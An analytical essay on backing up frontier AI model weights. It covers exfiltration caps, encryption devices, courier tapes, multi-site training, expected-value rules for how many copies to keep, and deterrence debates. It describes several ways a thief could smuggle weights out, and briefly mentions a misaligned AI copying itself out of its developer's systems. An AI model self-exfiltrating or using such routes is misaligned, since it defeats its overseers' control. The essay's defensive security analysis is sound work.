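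The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each organization has to choose one low enough, given the size of its model, that theft would take unacceptably long, and the appendix lists the exact thresholds as an open question. The method also depends on the model being much larger than any data that legitimately has to be sent out. Thiergart and colleagues require "alternative controls" where it isn't. Backups are an obvious example, since a full checkpoint is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights.

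Outside the enclaves, the draft allows encrypted network links between a developer's buildings. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. These devices protect data only in transit, because matching devices at the other end decrypt it. To keep a checkpoint unreadable in storage, the developer would also need to encrypt the checkpoint itself before sending it.

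Because the draft has no control for backups or alternate sites, a developer would have to derive a backup procedure from the rules on transfers, and would probably choose encrypted tapes. It would also have to decide whether an encrypted checkpoint counts as protected information. If it does, storing the tapes would be expensive, because the storage site has to meet the draft's building rules, which require shielded walls, no windows and at least two of the most thoroughly vetted staff present whenever anyone is inside.

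The draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. It also raises the question of what should happen when one of these devices breaks. The devices "fail closed", which means they stop all traffic rather than let it through unencrypted. This keeps the data secret but interrupts the backups, so a developer that relies on such a link needs spare devices.

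### Three exits for backups

The developer can keep the low cap for ordinary traffic and send its backups out by a different route. The table compares three options for the illustrative run, assuming one copy a day. Without any offsite copy, the expected loss from the site's destruction would be $10 million.

| Exit for the backup | Age of the latest copy if the site is lost | Expected loss | What a thief inside the cluster would also need |
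|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 10 Gb/s link to one address | 4 to 28 hours | $132,000 | Access to the backup site |
| The same link, behind an encryption device | 4 to 28 hours | $132,000 | The key, as well as the encrypted file |
| Four tapes a day by courier | 3 to 27 hours | $128,000 | A way to get a readable tape or disk past the guards |

The recovery point is almost the same in each case, so the developer can choose mainly by how well each exit resists theft.

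### A separate link to one address

A dedicated link connects the training cluster only to the backup site. The devices at its two ends accept traffic only from each other, and a team other than the cluster's administrators controls their settings. Otherwise, an intruder with an administrator's password could change the destination and send data anywhere at high speed.

Someone inside the cluster could still send readable weights over the link in place of an encrypted checkpoint. The thief would then need an accomplice or a second break-in at the backup site to get them out. The backup site therefore needs its own cap on outbound data, which can be lower than the training site's because the backup site normally only has to confirm that files have arrived.

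An uncompressed checkpoint is almost exactly the same size every day, so the developer can also use a counter on the link to cut the connection after 14 TB. A thief who tried to add 0.5 TB would exceed that limit by 3.6%. Compression would save about 3 TB a day, but the size would then vary, and the limit would need a larger margin. On a fast link, the steadier size is probably worth more than the saving. The counter can't stop a thief from sending weights in place of part of the checkpoint, but the distant site can find the resulting gap in the backup by comparing checksums.

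A low cap at the backup site slows recovery. At 1.5 Mb/s, the checkpoint would take 840 days to come back. The developer can put the backup in the same building as the standby cluster, carry the disks to wherever training will resume, or lift the cap in an emergency. Lifting the cap is the fastest option if the standby cluster is far away, but an intruder might stage an emergency to get the cap lifted, so several people should have to approve it after confirming by phone that the training site is gone.

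### Encryption that training staff cannot control

An outbound filter can't distinguish a backup from stolen weights if both are encrypted, because all well-encrypted data looks random. A rule that lets encrypted files through would therefore let a thief encrypt the weights with their own key and send them out. The developer can avoid this by placing a sealed encryption device between the cluster and the fast link, leaving no other machine cabled to that link, and giving the key to a separate team. Everything sent through the device is then unreadable without that team's key.

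With this arrangement, a thief inside the cluster gains little from the fast link, even with an accomplice at the backup site, unless they also have the key or can exploit a flaw in the device. Otherwise, readable weights can leave only through the ordinary exit, at 1.5 Mb/s.

The intruder could still ruin the backup by sending random numbers in place of a checkpoint. The device would encrypt them just the same, and staff at the backup site can't read the encrypted files. Only a restore test by people with access to the key would reveal the damage.

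Thiergart and colleagues would build this protection into the training chips. In their design, a chip encrypts its data before the host, the ordinary computer that controls it, can read it. An intruder who took over the host would find only encrypted weights. But commercial chips don't yet meet all the draft's requirements. According to the draft, memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and manufacturers don't promise protection against someone who physically attacks the chip. New security features take years to design into chips, so for now a separate device is more practical, although it leaves the weights readable inside the cluster.

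A developer could connect two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row, to guard against a flaw in either. If the stored files keep both layers of encryption, restoring them requires two keys. With a 1% chance that each key is unusable, as in the earlier example, the chance of losing the model rises from 0.06% to 0.08%. That added risk seems reasonable if it means not having to trust a single manufacturer.

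### Tapes and disks by courier

A courier who carries one 14 TB checkpoint a day moves data as fast, on average, as a 1.3 Gb/s network link. Four tape drives can write the checkpoint in 2.4 hours. If the van is far enough away an hour later, the copy is safe 3.4 hours after the cluster saved the checkpoint, slightly sooner than over a 10 Gb/s link. The rest of the trip affects only the recovery time, because a tape on the road is safe from a fire at the training site. A war, however, may also close the roads and airports.

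Couriers let the developer keep a low cap on every network connection, or have no outside connection at all, but they also mean that people regularly carry data out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data center only physically or through its internet connection. Tightly limiting the connection therefore gives a thief more reason to try carrying the weights out, and guards who let four cartridges through every afternoon may not notice a fifth.

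The guards also can't see what is on a tape. A full checkpoint split across four 30 TB cartridges leaves 106 TB of free space, enough for more than 50 readable copies of the 16-bit weights. A thief who could write to that space would need an accomplice on the route but no extra cartridge. The tape drives should therefore sit behind an encryption device like the one on the link, in a locked room that the training staff can't enter. Two people can then check each cartridge's serial number against a list and seal the cartridge in a tamper-evident bag. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorized people for operations on weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

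If the developer brings used tapes back, someone could add malicious software to them on the way. The developer can avoid this by using new cartridges every day. At the prices quoted earlier, 400 cartridges cost about $110,000, roughly the cost of 16 minutes of the illustrative run.

Anthropic says that when it built prototypes of isolated networks, it gave other work priority over the matching physical controls. In October 2026 it added the physical security of its data centers to its goals. If a developer cuts its network connections before it can search people at the door, the risk may only shift from theft over the network to people carrying copies out.

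A developer that trains in one building is probably safest using couriers and an encryption device together, because they don't require a fast line out of the building. A dedicated link is more convenient and can run at night without staff. It can also send an emergency copy without anyone having to find a driver, which could matter if the developer has only a few hours' warning.

### Training spread over several sites

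A developer that trains one model at several sites already needs fast links between them. Suppose the illustrative run uses two sites that each hold the whole model and exchange gradients, at 16 bits per weight, after every 20-second step. Each site must send 2 TB every 20 seconds, or 800 Gb/s. Some training methods let the sites work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. If each site sends 2 TB every 500 steps, it still needs an average of 1.6 Gb/s, more than a daily backup needs.

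The usual objection to a backup link is that no fast connection should leave the building, but this no longer applies once the developer has a fast link to a second training site. Sending the checkpoint there adds little risk of theft, because that site already has readable weights. It would also still have the latest weights if the first site burned down. But the copy there is a live replica, so the developer still needs separate, locked copies.

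Outbound limits still help here, but they have to apply to all the sites as a group, with a full-speed link between sites and a cap on every exit to the outside world. An intruder at either site could then reach the whole model but would still need weeks to get it out. The protected area now includes more buildings and staff, and its weakest exit determines how long a theft takes. The blogger's summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that attackers have more places to try as the company adds computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others.

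Thiergart and colleagues accept the opposite tradeoff. They acknowledge that their ban on network connections between enclaves might make training across sites impossible. The only workaround they mention, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A developer whose largest building can't hold enough chips for its next model would have to train a smaller model, wait for a larger building or give up the strict cap. Competitors that don't follow the standard wouldn't face that choice, so developers will probably resist this rule more than any requirement to put backups on tape.

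## Choosing how many copies to keep, where and in what form

Each added copy makes the developer less likely to lose the model and makes theft more likely. A developer can compare these effects by estimating both in dollars. For the illustrative run, a second copy is nearly always worth having if it is encrypted, while the case for a third depends mostly on where it is stored.

### A rule for one more copy

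The comparison needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|
| n | Full copies the developer already has, including the one at the training site | 1 or 2 |
| p | Chance of losing any one site during the run | 2% |
| q | Chance that someone steals any one copy during the run | 0.5% |
| L | Cost of losing every copy | $1 billion for a finished run |
| H | Harm that a theft would do, to the developer and everyone else | Unknown |

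If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all n copies is pⁿ. A further copy helps only if all the others are gone and it survives, which has a chance of pⁿ(1 − p). Similarly, it adds a theft only if nobody steals any of the others and someone steals the new one, which has a chance of q(1 − q)ⁿ. One more copy therefore pays if

pⁿ(1 − p)L > q(1 − q)ⁿH

If the only copy is at the training site, the left side is 0.02 × 0.98 × $1 billion, or $19.6 million, and the right side is just under 0.5% of H. The two sides are equal when H is about $3.9 billion, so a second full copy is worth keeping if a theft would do less harm than that. For a third copy, the left side falls to $392,000 and the right side hardly changes, so the limit on H drops to about $79 million. A fourth copy would be worth keeping only if H were below $1.6 million, and a trillion-parameter model worth stealing is surely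 worth more than that.

As a rule of thumb, a second readable copy is worth keeping if a theft would do less than about four times the harm of losing the run. A third is worth keeping only if a theft would do less than about a twelfth of the harm of losing the run.

Encryption changes these limits far more than another site does. If the added copy is encrypted and a thief who takes it also gets the key 5% of the time, the copy's effective q falls to 0.025%. The limits then rise twentyfold, to about $79 billion for a second copy and $1.6 billion for a third.

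All the inputs are illustrative. The next table changes one at a time to show how much each matters.

| Change | A second copy pays if H is below | A third copy pays if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.9 billion | $79 million |
| p falls to 1% | $2.0 billion | $20 million |
| p rises to 10%, as it might near a war | $18 billion | $1.8 billion |
| q falls to 0.05% | $39 billion | $785 million |
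| q rises to 5% | $413 million | $8.7 million |
| L falls to $500 million | $2.0 billion | $40 million |
| The added copy is encrypted (key taken in 5% of thefts) | $79 billion | $1.6 billion |

The chance of losing a site matters most for the third copy, because the rule squares it. For the second copy, p, q and L matter about equally, so the developer should worry most about whichever it knows least well. That is probably q, since thefts often go unnoticed. A developer knows what it has spent on a run to within a few percent, but its estimate of the risk of theft could easily be off by a factor of ten.

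H is even harder to estimate. RAND describes the assessment of whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society as a nascent field. But the developer only needs to judge whether H is above or below the limit. If 1 theft in 100 led to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, that possibility alone would put H at $10 billion. A second readable copy would then be a mistake, but an encrypted one would still be well worth having.

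For simplicity, the rule counts only the first theft, although a model held by both a rival state and a criminal group may do more harm than one held by either alone. It also leaves out the cost of storage, which is trivial here, and assumes that every backup is up to date, which is close enough to true if copies are made daily.

### One event that reaches every copy

The largest error in the rule is the assumption that sites fail independently. The strikes in the Gulf damaged data centers in two countries within about a day. One administrator may be able to delete or read the copies at every site, and one software flaw may let an intruder into all of them. To include such events, let c be the chance that a single event destroys every copy and d the chance that a single intruder steals from every site:

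chance of loss = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

chance of theft = d + (1 − d)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Here p and q cover only the independent risks. As n grows, pⁿ shrinks toward zero but c stays the same, so no number of copies can bring the chance of loss below c. Adding copies doesn't reduce d either.

Suppose a quarter of the 2% risk to the training site comes from events that would destroy every site, and a fifth of the 0.5% theft risk comes from intruders who could reach every site. Then c is 0.5% and d is 0.1%.

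| Full copies | Loss, all risks independent | Loss, with shared causes | Theft, all risks independent | Theft, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.52% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.50% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.50% | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Adding copies beyond the second hardly reduces the chance of loss but keeps raising the chance of theft. That chance rises a little more slowly than it would with independent sites, because an intruder who can reach every copy gains nothing from an extra one. This doesn't justify sharing administrators across sites, because the same intruder can also defeat a scheme that divides the key among them.

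In this example, a third copy exposed to the same events as the first two reduces the expected loss by $223,000. A third copy that those events can't reach reduces it by $5.1 million, and the limit on H for a third readable copy then rises from $56 million to about $1 billion. A developer with two copies in the same region, or with the same cloud provider, will usually do better to move one of them than to add another.

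Backups encrypted with the same key can also fail together, because none of them can be read without it. If the key has a 1% chance of being unusable, the illustrative developer has a 0.06% chance of losing the model with one backup and a 0.02% chance with two. Further backups barely lower the risk, because the developer would still lose the model if it lost both the training site and the key. At that point, keeping a spare key in a different safe would help more than adding a third 14-terabyte backup.

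The same attacker can also cause both loss and theft. Someone who steals one copy and destroys all the others has the only copy of the model, which could matter more to a government than the theft or the loss alone. A surviving backup prevents this, though it can't undo the theft.

### During the run, after release and after a bad test result

Early in the run, the developer has little to lose. After ten days, starting again would cost the illustrative developer $100 million, so a second readable copy is worth keeping only if a theft would do less than about $400 million of harm. By day 50 that limit is about $2 billion. The chances of fire and theft during the rest of the run both shrink as the end approaches. This barely affects the case for a second copy, because the two chances shrink together, but it greatly weakens the case for a third. With ten days left, the chance of losing any one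 site is only 0.2%, and a third readable copy is worth keeping only if a theft would do less than about $8 million of harm, even with L at its full $1 billion.

H also grows during the run, though probably less evenly. A model that is useless to a criminal on day 60 might be able to write working cyberattacks by day 75, and the team may not find out until it tests the model on day 80. By then, copies from day 75 are already in storage. The developer should therefore choose a form of backup that suits the model it expects to have at the end of the run.

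After release, a backup reduces the risk of losing the model much less, because servers in many data centers also hold the weights. Most of the remaining danger comes from events that could destroy every copy in use, such as a mistaken command that deletes the model everywhere. One encrypted copy of the weights, locked against deletion, protects against this. The developer no longer needs the optimizer state unless it plans to continue training, so it can delete most of its old checkpoints as their locks expire.

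If the developer publishes the weights, H for an additional copy falls to zero. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once anyone can download it. The developer can then keep as many copies as it likes, but it should still protect any unpublished checkpoints that are more capable than the released version or lack its safety training.

The hardest case is a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some of their companies' unreleased models belong in this group, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The developer of such a model has to decide whether to keep even one copy. With n set to zero and L as the value of still having the model, the rule compares 0.98L with 0.005H. A single readable copy is then worth keeping for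 100 days only if a theft would do less than $196 billion of harm. If the developer deletes every readable copy and keeps one encrypted file, the limit rises to about $3.9 trillion.

That result is too reassuring, because an archive may last for years and its theft risk grows every year. L may also be far below $1 billion if the company can never sell the model. The best reason to keep the model may be research, since a team needs the weights to study how it became dangerous or to test defenses against similar models. But the team would need the weights unencrypted, at least for a while, and the low effective q applies only while the file stays encrypted.

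Other governments may not believe that a developer has deleted a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that once others know a model exists, it could be infeasible to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is true. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster, so inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy by watching the large data centers. Barnett concludes that it is far easier not to train such a model in the first place. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

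Each backup makes the proof harder, because it adds a place where someone could have made another copy. A signed record of every copy, from upload to shredding, would help the developer account for those it made itself, but inspectors would still have to trust that the record is complete. A developer that thinks it may one day need to provide this proof should keep few backups, and keep them on numbered tapes rather than in cloud storage, where the provider may make further copies for its own protection.

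The model itself may also threaten the backups. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Laboratories increasingly use their own models to run their computers, but a developer should not let a model it distrusts operate the upload service.

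### Whose harm counts

The rule counts harm to everyone, but the developer makes the decision. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm, including $1 billion to the developer in lost sales and reputation. The second copy would then have the following expected gains and losses.

| | Developer | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of losing the run | +$19.6 million | 0 | +$19.6 million |
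| Theft risk, readable copy | −$5.0 million | −$44.8 million | −$49.8 million |
| Theft risk, encrypted copy | −$0.2 million | −$2.2 million | −$2.5 million |

A readable copy gains the developer $14.6 million but leaves society as a whole $30 million worse off. A company acting in its own interest would therefore keep a copy that the public would want it to delete. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond its own organization, and wants policymakers to be able to discuss with companies how they manage such risks.

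Encryption greatly reduces the conflict in this example but doesn't remove it. Everyone else still faces an expected loss of $2.2 million and gains nothing, but the developer gains enough to make the copy worthwhile overall. A regulator could therefore achieve more by regulating the form of backups than by limiting their number. Making developers liable for the full harm of a theft would also encourage safer forms of backup, though few companies could pay damages on the scale of a catastrophe, and a victim might never be able to prove which copy the thief took.

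The public also has some interest in the developer not losing its model. A laboratory with its only good copy in one building may resist any request to switch that building off. If the safety team wants to stop the run for two weeks, or the government wants to evacuate the site, managers may worry that the machines won't come back as they were, or that someone will seize them. The same fear of losing everything could lead them to keep a run going through a warning they would otherwise take seriously. With a tested copy elsewhere, a two-week stop costs the illustrative developer perhaps $140 million in idle chips, but no longer puts the whole $1 billion at risk.

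But the same copy makes it easier to ignore an order to stop, because a developer could shut down the inspected site and resume training at another. Dividing the key could help here too. Suppose any two of three shares can rebuild the key, and the developer holds one share while two outside bodies hold the others. The developer then can't open the backup without the consent of at least one outside body, and losing any one share does no damage. The two outside bodies could rebuild the key together, but they would still need the encrypted file. Dividing the key doesn't restrict the use of readable weights on the training cluster, so an inspector who wanted to prevent a secret restart would also have to watch those.

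The weight this argument deserves is a matter of judgment. There is no public case of a laboratory refusing to pause because it lacked a backup, and commercial pressure seems a more likely reason to keep going. The argument supports keeping one reliable copy, but not a third or fourth.

### Surviving copies and the threat of sabotage

Some strategists would want a developer's model to remain easy to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states may deter each other from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). A state that tried to gain sole control of one could expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, then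 move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centers.

Backups weaken the early steps of this ladder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that interfering with training can at best set a developer back somewhat, because the developer can restart or return to the last good state. Damaging hardware may not go far enough either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis also took part in role-playing exercises about a race between the United States and China, in which sabotage slowed the projects but never halted them, though Abecassis admits that this is a small sample. If sabotage only causes delay, a rival that wants to deter a project must threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

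Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an attacker can't count on a physical attack succeeding, because the developer could rebuild its data centers or move training to other facilities. That uncertainty may deter the attacker from trying.

Moving a run requires chips as well as a copy, however, and the copy restores only the training already done. In the earlier example, the site is lost at the end of day 80 and a new cluster takes 60 days to get. A day-old copy then lets the run finish 61 days late instead of 140. If attacks destroy so many chips that the wait is a year, the run finishes 366 days late instead of 445. The copy removes more than half of the delay in the first case but less than a fifth in the second. Attackers who know about the backup therefore have more reason to target chips, power supplies and chip factories than a single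 run.

A finished model is different, because it can run on a small cluster. If a copy survives, the owner can still use the model after the training site is destroyed. A rival that feared such a model would have to strike before training ended, or find and destroy every copy. This may be the most worrying effect of backups on deterrence, since it rewards an early attack based on uncertain information and could make a storage site in a third country a target.

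In reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state from racing. It pushes the state toward less risky methods and makes it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. They add that a state reveals its intentions if it hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate. They therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence might rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

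Other analysts draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear deterrence worked because both sides had weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. Mazarr would likewise disperse, hide and harden AI infrastructure and add redundancy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. On this view, an offsite checkpoint makes the world slightly safer because it reduces what an attacker could hope to achieve.

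A backup can discourage an attack in this way only if the rival knows it exists. A developer could announce that it keeps tested copies in several countries without saying where. If it kept their existence secret, the copies would protect it just as well against a fire, but a rival might attack, wrongly believing that one strike would be enough.

Both camps are arguing about a situation that may never arise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney multiplies three rough estimates (70%, 60% and 60%) to get a chance of about 25% that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney writes that people who favor deterrence by sabotage might want laboratories to stop short of the highest security level, so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. Those who would rather see the United States race ahead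 might want hardened data centers and training spread over many sites.

Sabotage may also do damage that no copy can repair. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or falsely claim to have done so, and make the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes. An older checkpoint would help only if the developer knew when the tampering began, and if the claim were false, there would be no such time to find.

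A single encrypted backup probably does little to upset the balance that Hendrycks and colleagues want. It leaves the chips exposed, and the scarcity of chips accounts for most of the delay. Few governments would see an ordinary precaution against fire as preparation for a bid for world power. A dozen copies in bunkers, each beside a standby cluster, would look more like such preparation. For the developer, the dispute is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about large backup programs, which the risk of theft already gives it reason to avoid.

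### Four arrangements compared

The last table applies the same assumptions to four arrangements for a run that is nearly finished, and treats the sites as independent. The expected cost includes losing the model, repeating the training since the latest copy, and theft. The tape's key has a 1% chance of being unusable, and a thief who steals the tape also gets the key 5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Recovery point if the training site is destroyed | Chance of losing the model | Chance of theft | Expected cost if H is $100 million | Expected cost if H is $10 billion |
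|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offsite copy | None; the run starts again | 2% | 0.5% | $20.5 million | $70 million |
| One readable copy, sent daily | About a day old at most | 0.04% | 1.0% | $1.5 million | $100 million |
| One encrypted tape, sent weekly | About a week old at most | 0.06% | 0.52% | $1.8 million | $54 million |
| Encrypted pieces and key shares at three sites, any two sufficient, sent daily | About a day old at most | 0.0024% | 0.51% | $0.6 million | $51 million |

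If a theft would do only $100 million of harm, any backup is much better than none, and the differences among the three are small. If it would do $10 billion of harm, the readable copy is worse than no backup, and the weekly tape is better than either. The tape's recovery point can be up to seven times as old as a daily copy's, but this adds only about $600,000 to the expected cost, while the readable copy adds nearly $50 million in theft risk.

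The three-site arrangement has the lowest expected cost in both columns, but this depends on keeping the sites separate. A 0.1% chance that one intruder can reach all three would raise its expected cost at the higher value of H by about $10 million, to $61 million, making the tape the better choice. A developer without enough trusted staff to run three separate sites should probably use an encrypted tape, with a spare key in another safe.

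Under every arrangement, theft of the readable weights from the training site accounts for $50 million of the expected cost at the higher value of H. Halving the risk of that theft would save $25 million, more than any of the three backups saves.
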